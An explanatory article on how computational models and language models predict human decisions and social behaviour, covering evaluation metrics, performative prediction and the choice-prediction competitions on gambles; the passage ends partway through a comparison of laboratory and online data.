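# How well AI systems can model social behaviour and predict human decisions

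## What does it mean for a machine to predict people, and how is success measured?

A computer model of human behaviour takes a description of some people and their situation and forecasts what they will do. The simplest models are formulas with two or three adjustable numbers, such as those economists use to estimate how many commuters will take the bus and how many will drive. The largest are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and computer scientists all build these models, but they do not always mean the same thing by "prediction", which makes their results harder to compare.

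AI systems need to predict people to do ordinary work. An assistant booking a flight has to estimate whether its user would accept a second stop to save $80. A driverless car approaching a crossing has perhaps two seconds to predict whether a man looking at his phone at the kerb will step out. Software that haggles for a buyer does better with a good estimate of the lowest price the seller would take. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists negotiating, working and even dating on someone's behalf among the hoped-for uses of digital twins, which are models meant to answer as one particular person would. A finance ministry considering a tax on sugary drinks wants to know how much less the whole country will drink, which it can't work out from information about a single shopper.

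### Targets and aims

The flight, crossing and haggling examples each require predicting one person's choice. The drinks tax example requires predicting the distribution of responses in a population, that is, what share of people will cut down and by how much, but not which people. In other cases people react to one another, and the target is a collective outcome, such as whether a rumour reaches a million readers or only forty. That outcome belongs to a network, meaning a set of people and the ties between them.

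A model can hit one of these targets and miss the others. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 73 of them choose A. A model that predicts A for everybody is right about 73 individuals but badly wrong about the population, because it forecasts that nobody picks B. A model that assigns 73 As and 27 Bs at random forecasts the population perfectly, but on average it matches only about 61 of the individuals (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.61). Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, note that when answers follow a bell curve, a model that reproduces the curve can make larger errors about individuals than one that always predicts the average. Conversely, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, caution that a simulation can predict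 each person well and still understate how much people differ.

Good forecasts of individuals are also not enough to forecast what happens across a network. Suppose a model correctly estimates the probability that each user of a social network will share a post they see. How far the post spreads still depends on who sees it first and who follows whom, and a few chance decisions early on can determine the outcome. Conversely, one can be fairly sure that some post will go viral this week without knowing who will share it.

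Predicting behaviour, explaining it and influencing it require different knowledge. A streaming company that wants to predict how many subscribers will cancel next month needs only a reliable pattern, such as a tendency for people who stop watching late at night to leave. To explain the cancellations, the company would need to know their causes, which might be a new baby, a lost job or a rival's new series. To influence them, it would need to know what an action such as offering a discount would change, which it cannot learn from the late-night pattern. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) classifies research by whether it aims at causes or accurate forecasts, and separately by whether it concerns the world as it stands or the world after somebody intervenes.

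In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts point out that people can explain an event afterwards even if nobody could have forecast it, and can forecast successfully with a model that nobody can interpret. They also warn that different tasks can go by the same name. For example, "predicting" how far a post will spread may mean forecasting when it is published, or watching it spread for a while and then forecasting the rest. Watching first generally gives much better scores and helps an editor spot a hit early, but it sheds little light on why some posts take off.

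### Accuracy, baselines and ceilings

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of predictions that match what people did. When answers lie on a scale, researchers often give partial credit. They divide the distance between the predicted and actual answers by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the formula that Peng and colleagues use gives 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Partial credit can produce high scores even when a prediction uses no information about the person. If people's real answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale, always predicting the midpoint would score 0.75 on average.

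So an accuracy figure needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the score of a simple rule that the model ought to beat. Among the 100 people above, always guessing A, the most common answer, scores 73%. A model that scores 75% is two percentage points better than that baseline.

An accuracy score also needs a ceiling to compare it with, because people are inconsistent. When asked the same question two weeks later, some will answer differently, with no change in their circumstances that a model could have picked up. Suppose people repeat their own answers 85% of the time, the baseline is 73% accurate and the model is 75% accurate. If 85% is the highest accuracy a model can reach (its noise ceiling), the model has closed 2 of the 12 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or one sixth.

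Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give this kind of ratio a name, completeness, and define it in terms of error:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

With the numbers above, that is (27 − 25) / (27 − 15), again one sixth. Some researchers instead leave out the baseline and divide the model's accuracy by the retest accuracy. The model then gets 75/85, or 88%, which sounds nearly perfect even though always guessing A gets 73/85, or 86%.

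The ceiling can be defined in different ways. Fudenberg and colleagues define it as the best score anyone could reach using the features the researcher has measured. They estimate it by table lookup, grouping all cases with identical measured features and giving each group the single prediction that produces the least error. If only age and sex are recorded, two 40-year-old women with opposite opinions must get the same prediction, which lowers the ceiling. A model close to this ceiling may still predict poorly, and improving it requires more information about the people, because a better formula could add almost nothing. The method needs many observations for each combination of features, so it can't be used on data as rich as a long interview.

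Retest agreement is also flawed because it is not strictly an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose each person has a settled preference and answers in line with it 92% of the time. Two sittings would then agree about 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92 when both answers follow the preference, plus 0.08 × 0.08 when both depart from it). But a model that knew everyone's settled preference would be right 92% of the time. On that assumption, the model in the example has closed 2 of 19 points, or about a tenth of the gap rather than a sixth. Park and colleagues call their two-week retest a benchmark, which is a safer term than "upper limit". Retesting is still the most convenient benchmark for individual answers, since it only requires people to answer the same questions twice. It is rarely possible for collective outcomes, since nobody can rerun an election. In 2017, Hofman, Sharma and Watts described how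 to set limits on predictive accuracy for complex social systems as an open problem.

Population forecasts need their own score. A common one is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted answers would have to be moved along the scale to match the real distribution. If A and B are the ends of a scale of length one, the model that predicts A for everyone scores 0.27, because 27 of its 100 answers would have to be moved the full length. The model that assigns answers at random in the right proportions scores zero. Kolluri and colleagues argue that matching the distribution matters more for simulated experiments than individual accuracy, because the statistics an experimenter computes depend on the distribution of answers in each condition.

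### Correlation and probability

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. To compute the correlation across people, researchers take one question and compare all respondents' predicted answers with their actual ones. An example from Peng and colleagues shows why accuracy is no substitute for correlation. Two people of similar background rate how little control they feel they have, and their answers are 2 and 4 out of 7. One model predicts 3 for both. A better-informed model predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the models are equally accurate, but only the better-informed one identifies who feels less in control. That ordering may be all a company needs when deciding whom to approach, but a doctor deciding whether someone's score calls for treatment needs an accurate prediction of the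 score itself.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlation across people on one question from correlation across questions within one person. The two have similar names, and confusing them can make a model look far better than it is, because a high within-person correlation is easier to get. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I care about my family" than with "I enjoy sitting in traffic", so a model that gives every respondent the average answer to each question will correlate well with almost anyone's answers, even though it can't tell any two people apart.

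Policy forecasts often aim to predict a treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with not intervening. Each experiment or intervention supplies one data point, and the correlation across treatment effects shows whether a model ranks strong interventions above weak ones, but not whether it gets the sizes of the effects right. Suppose three reminder letters raise on-time tax payment by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model forecasts 5, 10 and 20. The correlation is a perfect 1, and an official could use the forecasts to choose the best letter, but would overestimate its effect by a factor of five when budgeting for the revenue. With so few interventions, one odd result can also change the correlation greatly.

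Squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result, penalises forecasts that get the size of an effect wrong. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) uses it for most of its forecasts and adds an upper limit on accuracy, an "oracle" that makes the best possible prediction given the experiment's results. Even the oracle has some expected error, because an experiment measures the true effect only roughly.

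All the measures so far can work with a prediction that simply names the person's choice. Many models produce a probability, and the usual score for that is the negative log-likelihood. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, with the sign reversed. A probability of 0.8 on the actual choice gives a score of 0.22, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Researchers average the scores over all the choices, and lower is better.

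Unlike accuracy, the score penalizes misplaced confidence. In the invented case, a model that gives A a probability of 0.73 for every person has an average score of 0.58, a little better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 for every person has the same 73% accuracy, but its average score is 1.25 because it is penalized so heavily for the 27 people who chose B. This difference is important for a car at a crossing, which should slow down if there is a 5% chance that the man steps out, even though he will probably stay put.

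### Language models and held-out tests

Many of the newer attempts to predict people use large language models. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word), and the developers adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. This again reduces the negative log-likelihood. Usually they then train the network further to follow instructions. To forecast a person's answer to a question, a researcher puts a description of the person and the question into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and reads off an answer or the probability of each possible answer. In one example from Kolluri and colleagues, the prompt describes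 a person's age, race, gender, ideology and income, then gives a news headline and a question with answers from 1 to 7.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a narrower set of data, in this case records of human choices. Kolluri and colleagues use records that each contain a person's attributes, the version of the experiment that the person saw, the question, and the person's answer. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of those answers, so that a network built to continue text becomes one that predicts responses. Researchers can also train on pairs of answers to the same question, one from the person being modelled and one from somebody else, and adjust the model to favour the first. This emphasises the differences between individuals.

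A large network can reproduce much of its training data, so a fair test needs held-out data, which researchers keep out of training. The difficulty of the test depends on what they hold out. If they hold out people, the training data still contain other people's answers to the same questions, and a model can do fairly well by predicting the usual ones. If they hold out tasks, the model may have trained on records from the same study, but none for the question or version of the message being tested, so it has to rely on what it learned from other tasks. If they hold out whole studies, the training data contain nothing from the experiment, and the topic, wording and answer scale may all be unfamiliar. A claim that a model "generalises" means little unless the reader knows which of these tests it was given.

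If a held-out study's findings were published before developers collected a language model's training text, the model may be partly recalling the results instead of predicting them. Peng and colleagues call this leakage, and they included unpublished and newly designed material in their tests. Researchers can also spoil a test by trying twenty versions of a model on the same held-out data and reporting the best score, which is then partly due to luck. Where data are plentiful, Hofman, Sharma and Watts recommend splitting the data into three sets: a training set to fit the models, a validation set to choose among them, and a test set that researchers use only once, for the final score.

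## Why is human social behaviour hard for computers to model?

A model of people can fail for the same reasons as any other model, such as too little data or a badly chosen formula. Social behaviour adds several difficulties of its own. These affect human forecasters as well as computers, and modellers can at least partly overcome each one.

### Hidden causes and changeable people

What people do depends on beliefs, goals and relationships that nobody can observe directly. If Priya turns down a Friday drink with her colleagues, she may be short of money or she may dislike their company. The two explanations lead to different forecasts if the boss offers to pay next week. Suppose a model treats them as equally likely at first, and assumes that Priya would accept a free drink 80% of the time if she were short of money and 20% of the time if she disliked her colleagues' company. If she accepts,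 the probability that money was the problem rises from 50% to 80%. A second refusal of a drink at full price would not change the probabilities if both explanations made it equally likely. Modellers therefore need to find situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour, or ask her. There is a proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences without some assumption about how people turn goals into choices. Relationships are also hard to observe, since forty emails a week between two colleagues may mean a friendship or a dispute over a budget.

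People also differ from one another, and each person changes over time. Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, contrasts this with mechanics, where the same laws apply to a ball kicked in New York and a rocket fired from Kenya. In *Volatile Decision Dynamics* (Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, 2018), nine players repeatedly chose between two options representing roads, and each road paid less as more players chose it. Some players switched often and others mostly stayed put, so an average switching rate would have described neither group. Over hundreds of rounds, the players also learned to stay where they were once the two roads paid the same. A model fitted to the early rounds would therefore have predicted too much switching later.

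There is rarely enough data to build a separate model for each person. Someone who chooses A 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of choosing it five times or fewer in ten choices. Statisticians therefore start each person's estimate near the group average and move it towards that person's own record as the record grows. To keep up with changes in behaviour, they give recent choices more weight, which leaves them with even less data.

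Small changes in context can shift a person's choices even when the options stay the same. A patient may accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate but hesitate when told it has a 10% death rate. In one version of the road experiment, players saw only the payoff they had just received. In another, they also saw what they would have earned by switching. Players switched less in the second version, and its lowest earner made more in total than the highest earner in the first. Both versions had the same payoffs, so a model given only the payoffs could not have predicted the difference.

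Modellers can treat context as part of the input and vary it in experiments, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A shopping page with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 versions. Stafford points out that language models, like people, can reverse their answers when someone rewords a prompt. But the rewordings that sway a language model may not be the ones that sway people, so this doesn't make language models good models of human inconsistency.

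Much of the available data records what people say rather than what they do, because asking people is easier than observing them. Someone who plans to visit the gym three times a week may honestly say so in a survey and then go twice a month. People also misremember and give answers that make them look good. A language model that reproduced survey answers perfectly would reproduce these errors too. Records of behaviour are also incomplete. For example, a supermarket's loyalty card shows what a household bought there, but not who ate it or what the household bought at other shops.

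When researchers can link people's survey answers to records of what they later did, they can use the records to correct the answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people say they will vote, and official records show that 75% of those 800 did, along with 20% of the other 200. Turnout was 64% instead of 80%, and the researchers can use those two rates to correct their next survey. The correction will fail if the gap between what people say and what they do changes, perhaps because a close race gets more people to the polls.

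### People who respond to one another

In many situations, people's best choice depends on what others will choose, and those others are trying to predict them too. A striker taking a penalty knows that the goalkeeper has studied her past kicks, and the goalkeeper knows that she knows. If she usually shoots left, the goalkeeper has a reason to dive that way, which gives her a reason to shoot right. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In this case, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with specific probabilities, so even a perfect theory could predict only the probability of each choice. Other models assume that people work through only a few steps of this reasoning about each other.

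The road experiment had an equilibrium too. One road paid each player 34 points minus 4 for every player on it, and the other paid 28 minus 6 for every player. With six players on the first road and three on the second, everyone got 10, and a player who switched alone would get only 4 on the second road or 6 on the first. In the version with the extra information, players chose the first road about two-thirds of the time, as the equilibrium predicts, but they kept switching. After a quiet spell, one player would try the other road. This changed everyone's payoffs, and more players then switched than were needed to restore the balance. A modeller could have forecast the average traffic well but the individual moves badly. Because the players did not know at first that crowding lowered their payoffs, this is better evidence that people react to one another than that they deliberately outguess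 one another.

Behaviour also depends on who is connected to whom, and the number of possible networks grows extremely fast with group size. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair is either connected or not, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible networks. Three people can form 8 networks, five can form 1,024, and ten can form about 35 trillion. A class of 24 pupils can form about 10^83, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. If connections can run one way, as when one user follows another who doesn't follow back, ten people can form more than 10^27 networks.

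No data set can cover more than a small fraction of these patterns, and a researcher who studies friendships in a school usually sees one network, once or a few times. Modellers therefore assume that a few tendencies produced the network, such as befriending similar people or friends of friends, and estimate the strength of each. This approach is good enough for estimating how many friends a typical pupil has, but much less useful for forecasting whether a rumour will spread across the school if only one friendship connects its two halves.

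### People who respond to the forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. This can make the prediction come true. For example, if a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, the higher payments make default more likely. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on has no such effect, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that every prediction about people is performative.

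A prediction can also become false because it influences people's behaviour. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a motorway will be congested at 8 a.m., and every driver relies on it. On Monday it forecasts congestion, so the drivers take other routes and the motorway is empty. The developers retrain the app on Monday's data. On Tuesday it forecasts a clear road, so all the drivers take the motorway and it is congested. The forecast is wrong every day, however often the developers retrain the app.

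To analyse such cases, Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people respond to a model with parameters θ. They write ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a case z. A model θ* is stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

In other words, a stable model is optimal on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would change nothing. The motorway app has no stable version. Their main theorem gives a condition under which a single stable model exists and repeated retraining leads to it:

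ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or data change. Roughly, people must not react too strongly to changes in the model.

Suppose drivers respond in proportion to the forecast, so that the number of cars on the motorway is 1,500 minus half the number forecast. A forecast of 1,400 then produces 800 cars. If the developers retrain by always forecasting the latest count, a forecast of 800 produces 1,100 cars, a forecast of 1,100 produces 950, and the forecasts approach 1,000, the only one that comes true after publication. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.5. Now suppose drivers respond three times as strongly, so that ε is 1.5 and the count is 2,500 minus 1.5 times the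 forecast. A forecast of 1,000 would still come true. But a forecast of 1,100 produces 850 cars, 850 produces 1,225, and 1,225 produces about 660. Each error is larger than the last, and retraining moves the forecast further from 1,000.

Economists reached part of this result much earlier, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and a wide audience would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one public forecast will come true if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal. The response to the motorway app jumps from a full road to an empty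 one, so its line can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who randomises can give probabilities that match how often an event happens, even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes people's behaviour. But the forecasts may be useless. Suppose a motorway fills whenever an app gives a chance of congestion below 50% and empties otherwise. If the app randomly forecasts either 49.9% or 50.1% each morning, the road will be congested on about half of all mornings, as forecast, but the forecasts will explain none of the variation between mornings.

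A stable model can be less accurate than an unstable one. To adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank put their risk at 50%, and each ten-point increase in the risk score raises the default rate by two points. A score of 75% is stable, because 75% then default. A score of 83% is too high, because only about 77% default. But its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because it causes more borrowers to default, as it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

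Forecasters can try to account for how people will respond to a forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a model as an intervention whose effect on outcomes researchers can study, and *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024) proposes forecasting traffic from the routes the system itself has given drivers. Forecasters can also dampen the response. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (2020) presents a mathematical model in which routing apps keep drivers switching between highways, and regulating how fast drivers react steadies the flow. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) finds, also in a model, that averaging travel times over a longer period or having fewer drivers follow the app can help.

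Helbing and colleagues tried to reduce overreaction among human players by advising just enough of them to switch roads and the rest to stay. Overreaction fell to its lowest level in any version of the experiment. Players followed advice to stay about 92% of the time, but when advice to switch became less reliable, they followed it less often. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict how much people will trust the forecasts. The experiment involved only nine players in a laboratory, so the results may not apply to a city's rush-hour traffic.

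Economists know a closely related problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data reflect decisions people made under the policies of the time, and can break down when the policy changes. Unemployment, for example, had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government kept inflation high to create jobs, firms and workers would come to expect it and adjust prices and wages, and the extra jobs would disappear. Lucas accepted that models built on past patterns could still make decent short-term forecasts, but he objected to using them to compare policies.

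Putting a predictive model into use is a change of policy in this sense, and Perdomo sees the same central problem in both literatures. As a remedy, Lucas wanted models of how people make decisions, so that economists could work out how they would respond to an untried policy. The stability theorem requires only a limit on how strongly people respond, without an explanation of why, so it can't be used to predict how a very different model would change the data.

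### Chess, proteins and the social brain

Computers play chess better than any human and predict the structures of many proteins accurately, although both problems involve far more possibilities than anyone could list. The number of possibilities alone therefore does not explain why social behaviour is hard to model. The rules of chess are complete and fixed, so a program can play millions of practice games against itself with no doubt about who won. It can also safely plan for the opponent's best reply, because a plan that wins against the best reply also wins against worse ones. A negotiator who plans for a perfectly rational counterpart, however, may lose the deal. Predictions can also change what people do, while they have no effect on how a protein folds. Some social forecasts are still easy. Rush hour, for example, comes at much the same time every weekday because of working hours and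 habits.

Another argument is that social skill must be especially hard for machines because human brains evolved for it. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates evolved higher intelligence as an adaptation to complex social life, and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed this idea into the social brain hypothesis. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* defends the strict version, in which primates solved ecological problems by living in bonded groups and needed large brains to hold those groups together. The main evidence is that primate species with larger groups tend to have larger brains, particularly a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. According to *Mind the Gap; Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes* (Dunbar, 2008), this graded pattern appears only in monkeys, apes and humans. Among the other kinds of animals Dunbar compared,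 the species with unusually large brains are those that form lasting pairs.

Biologists still dispute the hypothesis. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats* cites newer analyses that cover many more primate species and challenge it. *Why big brains?* reports that much about the causes of large brains remains uncertain, and it includes the mental demands of finding food among the rival explanations.

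Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains why primate brains grew, and a task that required a large brain in primates is not necessarily hard for a machine. The hypothesis does give some reason to expect difficulty, because skills that evolution refined over millions of years can be far more complex than they feel, as engineers discovered when they tried to make robots walk. But evolution also shaped the human capacity for language, and computers have learned to write fluently from text. They can learn about social life from billions of written exchanges, which no ancestral primate had. Skill with a few dozen companions also does not necessarily carry over to forecasting a population. Behavioural scientists' forecasts were no better than those of simple models when researchers compared them in 2022.

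## How well can a model predict a single choice?

A choice between two gambles avoids many of the difficulties just described. The chooser doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, she can usually see every payoff and probability, and nobody shows her the forecast of her choice. Psychologists and economists have therefore used such choices for decades to test theories of decision-making.

### From payoffs to probabilities

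Suppose someone can have $50 for certain or take a 50% chance of $110, with nothing if she loses. The simplest theory is that people choose the option with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many repetitions. To calculate it, multiply each payoff x by its probability p and add up the results:

EV = Σ p·x

Expected value theory predicts that everyone will choose a gamble with an expected value of 55 over a sure 50. People are often more cautious. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin toss to win or lose $100. Most people would rather not play, although playing and declining both have an expected value of zero.

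Expected utility theory explains some of this caution by replacing each payoff with its utility, a measure of how much the money is worth to the person. If the second $50 is worth less to her than the first, she will value $100 at less than twice as much as $50. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces the probabilities:

V = Σ w(p)·v(x)

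The value function v flattens out as gains grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. If losing $100 counts twice as much as winning $100, the coin toss has a negative value and people should turn it down. The weighting function w raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Common forms of the two functions, for gains, are

v(x) = x^α and w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With the commonly used values α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5% and a 90% chance as about 71%. The extra weight on small chances could help explain why people buy lottery tickets.

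In the example, the sure $50 has a value of 50^0.88, or about 31.3. The $110 prize has a value of about 62.6, and half of that is also 31.3, so the value function alone makes the two options equal. But prospect theory gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, which reduces the gamble's value to 26.3. The theory therefore predicts that a person will choose the sure $50.

A model that always picked the option with the higher value would predict the same choice for everyone. To get a probability, modellers usually apply the logit rule, which computer scientists know as softmax:

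P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(V_A − V_B)))

The sensitivity η determines how strongly choices depend on the difference in value. With η = 0.2, the difference of about 5 gives a 73% probability of taking the sure $50. The probability would be 56% with η = 0.05 and more than 99% with η = 1. Using expected value instead, with the same rule and η = 0.2, gives a 73% probability of taking the gamble.

If 73% of people choose a sure sum over a gamble, it could be that each person would take the sure sum in 73% of repetitions, or that 73% of people would always take it. We can't tell which from the number of people who chose each option. Most research on gambles predicts these shares, so its results are mainly about groups.

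### The choice prediction competitions

Researchers who propose a theory often test it on problems that suit it. To avoid this, Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and other researchers organised open competitions in 2015 and 2018, in which entrants predicted choices in problems they had not seen. The organisers included gambles that produce the known departures from expected utility, and drew others from a much wider range. According to *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, they made sure the 2015 problems covered the patterns that prospect theory was designed to capture.

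The participants faced each problem 25 times, in five blocks of five. After the first block, they could also see what the other option would have paid. In some problems, they were not told the probabilities. Entrants predicted the share of people choosing each gamble in each block, and the organisers scored the predictions by squared error.

No version of prospect theory reached the top ten in 2015, as Bourgin and colleagues recount. The winner was a slightly modified version of the organisers' own baseline, a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It predicts that someone will choose A over B if

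(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

where BEV is the person's best estimate of each option's expected value, e is random error, and ST combines the results of imagining how each option might turn out. People in the model do this imagining in several ways. They may assume the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether they would win or lose, or pick the option less likely to leave them with immediate regret. In the $50 example, the worst outcome favours the sure sum (50 against 0), and so does considering only whether the person wins. Treating the outcomes as equally likely favours the gamble, because its average is 55. Regret favours neither, since the gamble beats the sure sum exactly half the time.

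Standard machine-learning methods did very badly when given only the payoffs and probabilities. The 2015 competition had few problems to learn from, and a flexible method can fit a small set of results almost perfectly by memorising its random variation. BEAST needed much less data because it already contained assumptions about what matters to people.

Researchers then looked for ways to give those assumptions to machine-learning methods. In 2017, Plonsky and colleagues added the components of BEAST to the inputs of a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicted better than BEAST itself, and adding BEAST's own predictions improved it further. BEAST-GB, which Plonsky and colleagues described in 2025, also feeds the behavioural theory into machine learning.

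Bourgin and colleagues instead built the theory into the training data. They generated about 100,000 new problems and used BEAST's predictions in place of human choices. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions, then fine-tuned it on the competition's real choices in very small steps so that it would not lose what it had learned. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained a network this way in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. Its squared error on the 2015 test problems was 0.0053, against 0.0098 for BEAST, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 percentage points instead of 10. Their random forest, which also used features from psychological theory, had an error of 0.0110, slightly worse than BEAST. Whether a theory improves a machine-learning model therefore depends partly on how researchers combine the two.

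The same technique can help with problems described in words. For example, *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) includes language models pretrained on 20,000 numerical choices that BEAST had labelled.

### What networks learned from thousands of gambles

Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a set of more than 240,000 human judgments on over 13,000 gamble problems, to find out what machine learning could do with more data. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed 9,831 of these problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They paid participants according to the outcome of one randomly selected gamble.

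Peterson and colleagues compared kinds of theory rather than fully specified theories. In expected utility theory, for instance, people multiply utilities by probabilities, but the utility function is left open. Peterson and colleagues kept the multiplication and trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best fitted the data. They did the same for prospect theory, with a second network for the probability weights. They then removed the remaining restrictions step by step, until a single network received all the information about both gambles and could combine it in any way.

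Each model was trained on about 9,000 problems and tested on about 1,000 others. One measure was how often the model correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred. The version of expected utility with a learned function scored 81.41%, the version of prospect theory 82.33%, and the unrestricted network 84.81%. The network got about 34 more problems right per thousand than expected utility did.

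The learned functions resembled those theorists had proposed. Extra money mattered less as the amount grew. The model gave too much weight to low and medium probabilities, but the overweighting was much weaker than in most applications of prospect theory. The functions needed only a quarter of the data (for utility) or a fifth (for prospect theory) to predict better than every classic formula in the comparison.

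The largest improvement came when the researchers let the value of one gamble depend on the other. In prospect theory, the chance of $110 is worth 26.3 whatever the alternative is. This can be a problem when people choose between a sure $50 and a sure $49. The values are 31.3 and 30.7, and with a sensitivity of 0.2 the logit rule predicts that 47% of people will take the $49, even though anyone who compares the two offers can see that $50 is better. Raising the sensitivity would fix this forecast but make the model overconfident about harder choices.

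Peterson and colleagues found that the simpler theories fell furthest behind on problems where one gamble was better in every outcome, and on problems where people had to choose between likely losses and high uncertainty. When they varied the information given to the models, the payoffs of the other gamble mattered most. Letting the weights also depend on both gambles' probabilities helped only a little. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021) concludes that the key problem with popular models of choice is that they value each option in isolation. BEAST's success in the competitions is consistent with this conclusion.

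Psychologists can learn little from an unrestricted network about why people chose as they did. Peterson and colleagues therefore built a simpler model, a "mixture of theories", which has two utility functions and two weighting functions. One utility function treats gains and losses alike, while the other makes losses count for more. One weighting function leaves probabilities as they are, and the other exaggerates low ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much each function contributes. If one gamble is clearly better, the model predicts, without using these functions, that a fixed share of people will choose it.

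This model correctly predicted the majority's choice in 84.15% of problems, almost as often as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. The researchers also adjusted it to individual participants and tested it on held-out choices. Its average squared error was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

The human-made theories tended to predict better than the networks when trained on as few problems as earlier experiments had used, but the networks tended to do better with thousands. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, predicted better than the original when data were scarce but slightly worse when they were plentiful. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists may have kept their theories simple partly because they lacked the data to support more complicated ones.

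Theory still improved predictions somewhat when the dataset had thousands of problems. In tests by Thomas and colleagues on choices13k, a network pretrained on BEAST had an error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0130 for the same network without pretraining. A random forest with psychological features did about as well as the pretrained network, with an error of 0.0103.

### The same problems with different people

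All these tests used new problems but drew on the same pool of people. A network trained only on choices13k did almost as well on the test problems as on the training problems, with errors of 0.0130 and 0.0125. Thomas and colleagues asked whether such a network would also work for the competition data. The 2015 competition participants were 446 people in laboratories at two Israeli universities, while the choices13k participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

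The table gives some of the results from Thomas and colleagues. The squared errors are multiplied by 100 for readability, so an error of 1 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

| Model and the human choices it learned from | Error on 2015 laboratory test | Error on choices13k test |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
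| Network pretrained on BEAST, online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Network without pretraining, online | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Random forest with psychological features, online | 1.44 | 1.03 |

The model that best predicted the laboratory choices did worse than BEAST on the online data, where its typical error rose from about 7 percentage points to about 17. Even the networks trained on the much larger online dataset predicted the laboratory choices worse than BEAST did.

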